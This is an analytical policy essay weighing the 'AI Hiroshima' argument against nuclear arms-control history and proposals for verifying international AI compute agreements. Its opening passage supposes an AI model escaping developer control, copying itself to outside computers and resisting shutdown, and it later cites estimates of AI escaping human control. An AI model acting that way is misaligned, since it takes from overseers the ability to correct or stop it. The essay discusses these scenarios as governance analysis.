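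A model that escapes its developer's control and harms nobody is close to the opposite case. Experts might learn more about AI from it than from any blackout, especially if the model had copied itself to outside computers and resisted attempts to shut it down. Wilkinson and colleagues say an AI crisis could take the form of a failure that reveals people have less control than they assumed. But an escape without victims would be a warning shot rather than a catastrophe, and without publicity it would be more like the secret Trinity test than Hiroshima. If it did lead governments to agree on rules, they would have acted without a disaster, as Cooper asked.

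A decade of growing fraud doesn't count as an AI Hiroshima on any reading of the phrase, even if the total losses exceed the cost of a long blackout. Each victim loses money separately, often without knowing that AI was involved, and no single week looks much worse than the one before. Of the cases considered here, fraud is also the one that readers in Britain are most likely to experience themselves.

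### Whether governments would know the cause

The United States wanted the world to know what had destroyed Hiroshima. Sixteen hours after the attack, President Truman announced that an American aircraft had dropped an atomic bomb and explained roughly what kind of weapon it was, so nobody had to investigate. Most people who attack with AI would have good reasons to hide their identity and methods, and even a terrorist group that boasted of an attack might exaggerate what its software had done.

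Britain faced a small version of this problem after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, when the government could only infer that the attackers had used AI. Such an inference may justify better defences at home, but it would not persuade a sceptical government in Washington or Beijing to restrict its own companies.

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that companies hold most of the data on what their models can do and how they fail, and have commercial reasons not to share it. Governments also trust each other's experts less than they used to. The paper borrows the term "focusing events" for rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm and hold attention long enough to overcome resistance. Even then, how people frame the event matters. If they see a blackout as one electricity company's failure, they will ask for a new manager, but if they see it as the first of many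 attacks that any country could suffer, an international response becomes possible. The paper calls for AI safety and security institutes to be given formal crisis duties in advance, partly so that someone credible can explain what is happening.

Governments could probably establish the cause of an accident at a company that cooperated, or of an attack that left good records on a developer's servers. They would be much less likely to establish the cause of a covert attack that used an open model. However many people a disaster kills, it is less likely to lead to rules on AI when AI is harder to identify as the cause.

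### Earlier nuclear comparisons

People had compared AI with nuclear weapons for years before Cooper did, usually to make a different point. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that named the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They ranked the danger but did not say whether it would take a disaster to produce rules. A month later, Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* argued that the comparison was distorting the debate about regulation. Chatham House also published Cooper's essay three years later.

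Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, came closer to Cooper's argument. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, he said the "Oppenheimer moment" of his generation was the arrival of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later campaigned for international control of it. Like Cooper, Schallenberg wanted rules before it was too late, but he was talking only about autonomous weapons.

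Before the Trinity test, scientists calculated whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a 2025 Guardian report, describes a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students that AI developers make a similar calculation. Developers would estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, named after Arthur Compton, the physicist who said he had approved the test after seeing the odds. Tegmark put the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. His estimate deserves less confidence than Compton's, because Compton's colleagues could use measured properties of nitrogen and AI developers have nothing similar to measure. But Trinity is a better comparison for loss of control than Hiroshima, because the fear was that the bomb's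 builders would set off something they could not stop.

In June 2026, RUSI published a statement by a peer retiring from the House of Lords who called superintelligent AI "a threat analogous in scale to that of nuclear war". Ten days after Cooper's July essay, a conference of Nobel laureates and other experts at the Vatican issued a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counted more than 200 participants, including staff of the leading AI companies. The declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also draws on nuclear history, but is gloomier than Cooper's essay. The signatories wrote that the world had a chance to avoid living in permanent fear when scientists were first developing nuclear weapons, and "We failed". They doubted that the nuclear agreement eventually reached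 was good enough, while Cooper regretted that it came late.

### Objections to the image

The bombing of Hiroshima was a deliberate act by a state at war. The bomb did not fall into the wrong hands, and nobody lost control of it. An elected government, Britain's closest ally, ordered its use, and it worked as its designers intended. British scientists had helped to build it, and in July 1945 Britain had formally consented to its use. Jiro Hamasumi, whose mother was pregnant with him when the bomb fell, told a United Nations conference in May 2026 that "Nuclear weapons were used because we went to war", according to Jiji Press' *Hidankyo Official Calls A-Bombs Devil’s Weapons in NPT Speech* (2026).

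Cooper could reply that "the wrong hands" in her sentence means whoever might get the bomb next, so she did not describe Hiroshima as misuse by criminals or terrorists. That makes the sentence consistent, but it doesn't explain why her examples of malign actors are all hostile states, gangs and extremists. Someone who took Hiroshima seriously as a precedent would also worry about what friendly governments might do with AI in a war, and would want rules that bind Britain and its allies.

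The image may also lead ministers to focus on sudden events and neglect slow harms, such as fraud or the gradual loss of trust in what people see online. Sudden catastrophes do deserve some priority, because governments can correct a slow harm as it develops but cannot reverse deaths. Cooper also spoke about crime and social cohesion, so she did not overlook other harms. Still, the test cases suggest that the objection is partly right, because anyone watching only for an event like Hiroshima would miss ten years of fraud and might misread an epidemic.

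The most personal objection is that the phrase trivialises the victims. Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' confederation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, do not appear to have commented on Cooper's use of it, but their recent statements on nuclear weapons suggest what they might object to. *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the city's mayor, Kazumi Matsui, warned at the ceremony a month after the essay that "Downplaying the inhumanity of nuclear weapons" could help to bring about "another Hiroshima or Nagasaki", by which he meant a literal nuclear attack. *No Means of Relief if Nuclear Weapons Used* (Jiji Press, 2026) quotes a September speech by Masako Wada, who survived the Nagasaki bomb as a one-year-old, in which she said that no country or international organisation could provide relief after a nuclear attack. After a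 long blackout, engineers can restart the power grid and other countries can send generators, so calling it a Hiroshima equates it with an event for which, on Wada's account, no relief is possible.

Disarmament campaigners connect AI with Hiroshima, but usually because they think it makes nuclear war more likely. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, called for guardrails on AI in weapons systems in an appeal under the slogan "No more Hiroshimas". Pugwash (2025), the scientists' disarmament movement, listed AI among the technologies affecting nuclear deterrence after a conference in Hiroshima.

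Not every link between Hiroshima and AI is offensive. After G7 leaders met in the city in 2023, Japan's government named the group's work on principles for AI developers the Hiroshima AI Process. In July 2024 representatives of 11 religious traditions chose Hiroshima for a Vatican-sponsored meeting on the ethics of AI. The programme from the Holy See Press Office (2024) included a survivor's testimony and a wreath-laying before the participants signed a set of principles. Religion News Service (2024) reported that they focused on how AI could contribute to peace rather than on an apocalypse.

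Those meetings began by considering the people who had died, and the participants did not use those deaths to measure something else. Cooper's original sentence is defensible by the same standard, because she named a real event and asked governments to prevent another catastrophe. The shortened "AI Hiroshima" is harder to defend because it turns the city into a unit of damage, and survivors may read it. About 100,000 survivors of the two bombings were still alive in 2025.

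## Whether nuclear agreement came only after Hiroshima

The dates support Cooper's third premise, that nuclear agreement came only after Hiroshima. The first lasting international accord on nuclear energy took effect almost twelve years after the bombing. But the dates don't explain why governments did so little before August 1945 or why agreement took so long afterwards.

### Attempts before August 1945

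Britain and the United States agreed on rules for the bomb before anyone had built one. At Quebec in August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt promised that neither country would use it against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they also promised not to tell any other country about the project unless both of them approved. This refutes the literal claim that agreement came only after Hiroshima. It does little to weaken Cooper's point, because she was writing about rules between rivals, and Britain and the United States were allies sharing the work on a weapon they both wanted.

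Some British officials also wanted rules between rivals, and Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, used government archives to show how hard they tried to get them. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British atomic project, had studied uranium chemistry and saw early how the bomb would affect relations between the great powers. In March 1944 he told Churchill that the world had to choose between international control and an arms race with the Soviet Union. He suggested inviting the Russians to help design the controls, and asked to tell the War Cabinet about the project. Churchill refused, and wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin.

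Anderson's group then turned to Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, whom British intelligence had smuggled out of occupied Europe. Bohr thought the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before it was ready. Churchill saw him on 16 May 1944 and kept interrupting him for half an hour. "He scolded us like two schoolboys," Bohr said later. The officials helped Bohr to see Roosevelt, hoping the president would persuade Churchill, and Bohr left that meeting in August thinking he had succeeded. Three weeks later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and rejected any international agreement on the bomb. In their memorandum, which appears in Nuclear Museum's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), they also called for enquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

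Hymans concludes that Churchill alone stopped Britain from campaigning for international control in 1944. That seems right about Britain, but Roosevelt also endorsed the refusal, and no one had consulted Stalin.

Scientists made the last attempt in June 1945. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, and argued that international agreement depended on trust. Dropping it on Japan without warning "may easily destroy all our chances of success", they wrote, because other countries would not believe that a government which had secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon now wanted to abolish it. But in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, writing for a panel of four senior scientists advising the American government, described colleagues who thought immediate use would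 improve international prospects, and said the panel was closer to their opinion.

Secrecy explains much of the inaction. Churchill kept the project from most of his own cabinet. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister eleven days before the bombing, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. Most governments could not have agreed to limit something they had never heard of. The years before 1945 are therefore a poor guide to how governments treat a publicly known danger such as AI. They are better evidence that leaders who think they are ahead would rather keep their lead than negotiate it away.

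### The first proposals

After Hiroshima, governments moved quickly at first. Attlee asked Truman for talks, and on 15 November 1945, 101 days after the bombing, the two of them and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, declared that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons (Truman Library, 1945). They proposed a United Nations commission to find ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protecting countries that kept the rules from those that cheated. The three leaders offered to exchange basic science at once, but would not share industrial know-how until there were enforceable safeguards.

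The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers backed the commission at a meeting in Moscow in December 1945. The UN General Assembly created it in London on 24 January 1946 with its first resolution.

This is the best evidence for Cooper's account. In 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt treated Bohr as a security risk for proposing international control, but by the end of 1945 international control was the declared policy of their successors. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of this period for people who work on AI and other new technologies, attributes the change largely to fear of the bomb, but also to the experience of a terrible war and a campaign by the scientists.

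Individual politicians changed their minds too. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, had wanted to make Stalin liberalise the Soviet Union before the two countries cooperated on the bomb. By September 1945 he had dropped that condition, as he told Truman in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945). He now wanted a pact in which the Soviets would stop developing atomic weapons, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that Stimson's change of position was helped by the fact that he was about to retire and had little to lose.

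American officials and scientists drew up the first detailed plan. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the committee responsible for it, but Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants did most of the work. In their report of March 1946, they argued that inspectors alone could not catch a cheat, since much civilian atomic work is also the first stage of making a bomb. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants also hoped the authority could "denature" reactor fuel, making it useless for bombs, but this proved impractical.

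### What Baruch and Gromyko demanded

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he changed the plan in ways that made it less attractive to Moscow. He presented his version on 14 June 1946, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a rival plan five days later.

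Baruch wanted an authority that managed all dangerous activities and had free access to inspect the rest. Gromyko wanted countries to promise not to make or use atomic weapons. In his plan, a UN committee would oversee the agreement, but each government would punish violations under its own laws. Stalin opposed having any foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union.

Baruch also wanted quick and certain punishment for violators. The five permanent members of the Security Council could each veto punishment, so he asked them to give up that right on atomic matters. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto. Critics in the United States, including the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, thought the dispute was pointless,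 because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten it with war whatever the voting rules were.

The question of who would disarm first mattered more. Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones only when the system of control was working. One of the first steps towards that system was a survey of uranium supplies, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium before the United States disarmed. Gromyko wanted governments to destroy every atomic weapon within three months of the treaty taking effect, which meant that the United States would disarm before anyone knew whether the controls worked. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and said that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

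The commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everybody understood this as a veto, because the plan could not work without Soviet participation. By early 1947 the plan had no chance of taking effect, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible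 or desirable.

The Americans were not much keener. By the middle of 1946, Truman's officials had lost hope of an agreement and were negotiating mainly for propaganda. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. If the American government expected such a long lead, it had little reason to give it up in return for promises.

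Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the talks. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have learned Soviet military secrets, while only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both governments, though they warn that historians have studied the American side much more thoroughly.

Hiroshima also made agreement harder in some ways. After the bombing, Stalin accelerated his atomic project and Britain restarted its own. It is less clear whether the Franck group was right about trust, because Stalin and Truman had many other reasons to distrust each other, from Poland to Iran. Public alarm also faded. Ten months after the bombing, The Spectator (1946) already described "the first shock of horror" as past and thought that keeping the subject in the public mind would take effort.

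### The McMahon Act and two more bombs

While Baruch was preparing his plan, Congress was deciding who should control atomic energy in the United States. Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946. It banned Americans from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

At Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. Truman, Attlee and King had later initialled a memorandum on "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy, the day after their public declaration. These promises were secret, and few members of Congress knew about them. Even before the Act passed, the governments were arguing over what "full and effective" meant. In May 1946, Acheson reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* that Attlee had urged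 King to take a strong position on the question.

In January 1947, days after the vote on the Baruch Plan, a small group of ministers in Attlee's government secretly decided to make a bomb without American help. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* treats the decision as political at least as much as military. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, was one of the strongest supporters of a British bomb, although a year earlier in Moscow he had helped to propose the UN commission.

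The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Groves began predicting that it would need twenty. Britain followed in October 1952. The number of nuclear weapons in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, so any disarmament agreement by then would have required dismantling far more weapons than Baruch's plan would have.

### The agreements that did come

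Governments made progress once they stopped trying to put the bomb under international ownership. Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, describes the alternative President Eisenhower offered in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN. Countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up trying to get a bomb. This is essentially the bargain Cooper praised in her essay, and it led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

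| Agreement | What it does | Date | Time since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons | Founded July 1957 | Just under 12 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground | Signed August 1963 | One day short of 18 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them | Signed July 1968 | Almost 23 years |
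| | | In force March 1970 | 24 years and 7 months |

All three were much more modest than the proposals of 1946. The founders of the IAEA left existing arsenals alone. The test ban did not stop anyone from building bombs, and the superpowers went on testing underground for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being, and promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit their arsenals until 1972, almost 27 years after Hiroshima.

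### Fallout, Cuba and mutual vulnerability

Concern about fallout did much to bring about the test ban. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and made all 23 of its crew ill, one of whom died. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Scientists then found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth, which gave parents far from any test site a reason to object. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban in 1958 and stopped testing for almost three years while they talked.

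The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped the negotiators finish the treaty. For thirteen days Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to a war that neither wanted, and both were readier to compromise afterwards. Inspection was still the main obstacle. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for secret underground tests, and the Soviets offered three. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty, since each side could detect most other tests from outside the other's borders. Gromyko, by then foreign minister, signed it for the Soviet Union.

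The Cuban crisis might not have led to any agreement if only one country had been in danger. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so a deal required the United States to give up its advantage and the Soviet Union to accept never catching up. By 1962 the American arsenal was still far larger, but each country could destroy the other's cities. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military power among the few changes that might have made agreement possible in 1946.

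The superpowers had a more selfish motive for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the superpowers did not want more competitors. The treaty comes closest to Cooper's point about the wrong hands, but by the time governments signed it, four countries besides the United States had the bomb.

Mutual vulnerability was probably the main reason for limits on arsenals. Fallout created the demand for a test ban, and the Cuban missile crisis mainly affected its timing. Hiroshima influenced all of this because Kennedy and Khrushchev knew what even a small bomb had done to a city, but by then they also knew what hydrogen bombs did in tests. Nobody can show that they would have failed to reach any agreement if the United States had never bombed Japan.

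### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Some of these agreements have lasted much better than others. Almost every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The IAEA still sends out inspectors, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty remains in force. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. They have about 12,000 warheads, down from a world total of around 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

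Limits on the largest arsenals are much weaker. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, restricted each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, five months before Cooper held up the nuclear consensus as a model, and no treaty has replaced it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

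### What the history does to Cooper's argument

Agreement mostly did come after Hiroshima. The exception, the Quebec Agreement, was a pact between allies. But because of the secrecy around the bomb, the 1940s are weak evidence for the point Cooper needs, that governments tend to wait for a disaster. The events of 1944 may be more useful to her than the story she told. Anderson and Bohr made essentially her argument before anyone had used the bomb, and two leaders turned them down because they preferred to keep their advantage. Early rules on AI would probably meet the same resistance from whoever is in the lead.

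Governments failed to agree on control of the bomb in 1946, even after the destruction of two cities. Cooper did not say that Hiroshima was enough to produce agreement, but anyone who reads only her sentence could easily think so. The failure strengthens her case against waiting, but it also makes her proposal look harder to achieve, since a warning is a weaker motive than a catastrophe. The 1963 test ban is more encouraging for her. Fallout and the Cuban crisis killed far fewer people than Hiroshima, yet they did more to bring the ban about. Governments can respond to a fright, but the treaty suggests that they do so most readily when the danger is mutual and the deal is narrow enough to verify.

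Britain both helped and hindered nuclear agreement. Attlee sought the talks that led to the UN commission, and Harold Macmillan, prime minister from 1957 to 1963, pressed the Americans for years to agree to a test ban. Britain was one of the three original parties to the resulting treaty, and the first nuclear-armed state to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Churchill blocked the earliest attempt at international control, and within days of the vote on the Baruch Plan, Attlee's ministers chose to build a bomb. The American and Soviet governments decided whether there would be an agreement. Cooper's claim, as PA Media summarised it, that Britain "helped to build" the consensus is fair, but it would be too generous to say that Britain led it.

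Britain also had a place in these negotiations because of its nuclear capability, which is separate from convening power. In 1945 it was one of three countries with the knowledge to make atomic energy work, and by 1963 it had its own hydrogen bombs. The Americans and Soviets needed Britain's signature on a test ban because it was carrying out tests. Its record in nuclear diplomacy therefore supports Cooper's sixth premise only if Britain has something in AI that the United States and China need as much.

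## How far AI can be governed like nuclear technology

Governments could check compliance with most of the nuclear agreements that lasted, such as the 1963 test ban. For Cooper's second premise to hold, and AI to resemble nuclear technology in the way that matters, governments would need to be able to find out in time what other countries are doing with AI.

### Comparing the two technologies

The comparison works best for scarce materials. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs at least tens of thousands of advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make these chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory. Chips are also harder to hide than bomb material. A car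 could carry the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, but 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need a building of about 2,000 square metres and 10 megawatts of power, roughly what 30,000 British homes use. This makes AI easier to control as long as so few companies can make the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, guesses that this advantage could fade by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view.

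Copying makes AI much harder to control than nuclear weapons. Unlike someone who steals a warhead, someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) can make any number of copies for almost nothing. The largest models take up terabytes, which may help a company notice the theft, but nobody can recall a model once it is public.

Private ownership also makes AI somewhat harder to control, though less so than copying does. Governments built the bomb, whereas companies build frontier models. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2022. Diplomats would therefore be making promises about laboratories that their governments do not run. However, regulators can fine a company, and its employees can talk to journalists more easily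 than the staff of a secret weapons laboratory could.

Both technologies have great civilian value, but inspectors can separate peaceful from military uses more easily with nuclear technology. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons use about 90%. AI has no such dividing line. *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, points out that a system built to diagnose diseases might also be able to create one. This overlap makes control harder, but it also gives governments more to offer a country in return for accepting inspections.

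Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect than nuclear violations, except at very large data centres. Nuclear violations leave physical traces. Seismometers pick up underground explosions, and inspectors can wipe surfaces in an enrichment plant to collect particles that show how far the operators enriched the uranium. But a forbidden AI training run uses the same chips and electricity as a permitted one, and smuggled chips do not set off radiation alarms at the border.

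Deterrence is also weaker for AI. Fear of retaliation has helped to stop nuclear-armed states from using their weapons, partly because the victim would usually know who had attacked. Britain could not say publicly who had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and gangs and terrorists have no cities to threaten in return. A threat of retaliation also cannot prevent an accident. Governments have lived with thousands of warheads because they could deter one another from using them, but they would have to depend more on stopping people from building or obtaining a dangerous AI model.

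Finally, AI changes faster than nuclear technology. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so a limit that governments set in kilograms fifty years ago still makes sense. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Developers also need less and less computing to reach a given level of ability. A limit on computing can therefore soon become too strict for ordinary research and too loose to prevent the danger it was meant to address.

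Nuclear-style controls therefore suit the training of frontier models much better than their use. This is a problem for Cooper because most of the criminals and extremists she worried about would use a model that someone else had trained. Controls on training would protect people from them only indirectly, by limiting which models they could steal or download.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and say where it is. Plant operators keep accounts of what enters and leaves. From time to time they also measure what they have, and inspectors compare the result with the records:

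material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships out 30 kg and then measures 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so a 2 kg gap is a reason to check the scales and pipes before accusing anyone. But in a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

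Because accounting cannot rule out theft from a large plant, inspectors also seal containers and install cameras that record between visits. Inspectors can tell from a seal whether someone has opened a container, though the seal doesn't prevent it. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion before the country could turn the material into a weapon, which for separated plutonium means within about a month.

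These methods work much less well against a country that hides a whole programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it give inspectors more information and let them take environmental samples and visit undeclared places at short notice. Even so, inspectors need the government's cooperation. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium.

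The IAEA does not inspect the largest nuclear arsenals. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept its inspections only at civilian sites that they choose to offer. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons under separate treaties. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need inspections more like those at Votkinsk than the IAEA's, because its main purpose would be to check the leaders rather than to stop other countries from joining them.

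### Methods for checking an AI agreement

Much of the recent research adapts these methods to computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is and that nobody is hiding any. It focuses on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that inspectors could leave smaller users alone.

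Registering chips is the equivalent of declaring uranium. Each new chip would get an identity at the factory, and a registry would track it to its data centre and eventually to its destruction. Servers in known places could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it coded messages and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

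Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that governments could trace many of the rest, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

A registry shows where chips are but not what they are computing. Power meters can help reveal training, which usually draws a lot of electricity for a long time. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, show more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, so inspectors could compare the record with the owner's account. Another proposal is to put a separate guard processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone breaks in.

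Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests on cooperative data centres, according to Ansari. But nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, as a government that signed an agreement intending to cheat would try to do.

Inspectors could also ask to repeat part of the work. They would need a computer that neither side could use to steal the other's models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have checked from the hardware up, which would repeat the work and report the result without revealing the model.

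In-person inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes furthest. It would require owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not determine, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This would be easy to verify but very expensive for the owners.

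Undeclared sites are the hardest part, as they were in Iraq. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence agency. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software that searched satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100 chips can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tried to hide it.

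| Method | What it can detect | What remains unproven | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that go missing | Whether governments can find the chips already sold | Engineering work but no basic research, according to Ansari |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips, broken seals | Whether inspectors could cover enough sites | Possible now, according to Scher and Thiergart |
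| Devices attached to chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Whether they would withstand a state trying to fool them | Under two years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | Whether owners could tamper with them | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread, in an estimate Ansari cites |
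| Whistleblowers and interviews | False declarations, secret sites | Whether people who know would speak | Little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Satellites and intelligence | Large hidden data centres | How well they find small or disguised ones | In use now |

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because armies will not let a rival examine the software in a drone. Their estimate for data centres is shorter than Ansari's for built-in meters, probably because inspectors could add separate devices without waiting for companies to replace their chips. On either estimate, the equipment would be ready around the start of the 2030s at the earliest, unless governments treated it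 as an emergency.

It is also easier to check how much computing a developer has used than whether the resulting model is safe. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises the work of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which wants outsiders to be able to confirm a model's abilities and whether its developer tested it properly. To do that, inspectors would need to know that they had been given the right model and that their tests measured the right things. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests too immature to settle many of the important questions.

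### Capping the computing in one training run

If the United States and China banned training runs of more than 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic sums that AI chips perform, a developer could still train a model on 100,000 H100 chips for about nine and a half months. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and might manage 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the limit is about 700 million chip-hours. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set this limit, while two others set limits 100 and 1,000 times lower.

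A company with a data centre of that size would have 876 million chip-hours a year. Suppose it declares that it used 500 million to train a new model and 300 million to answer customers' questions, and that its chips were idle for the other 76 million. The training run would be legal on these figures. But if the company invented some of the customers, it could have used those chip-hours for enough extra training to break the limit.

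Inspectors would first count the chips, compare them with the registry, and check the seals and cameras. Then they would check what the chips had been used for. They would need to verify only enough chip-hours to show that the rest could not add up to a violation. In this case, they would need proof that at least about 180 million chip-hours went to something other than the training run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting", and it is the closest thing in AI to accounting for plutonium.

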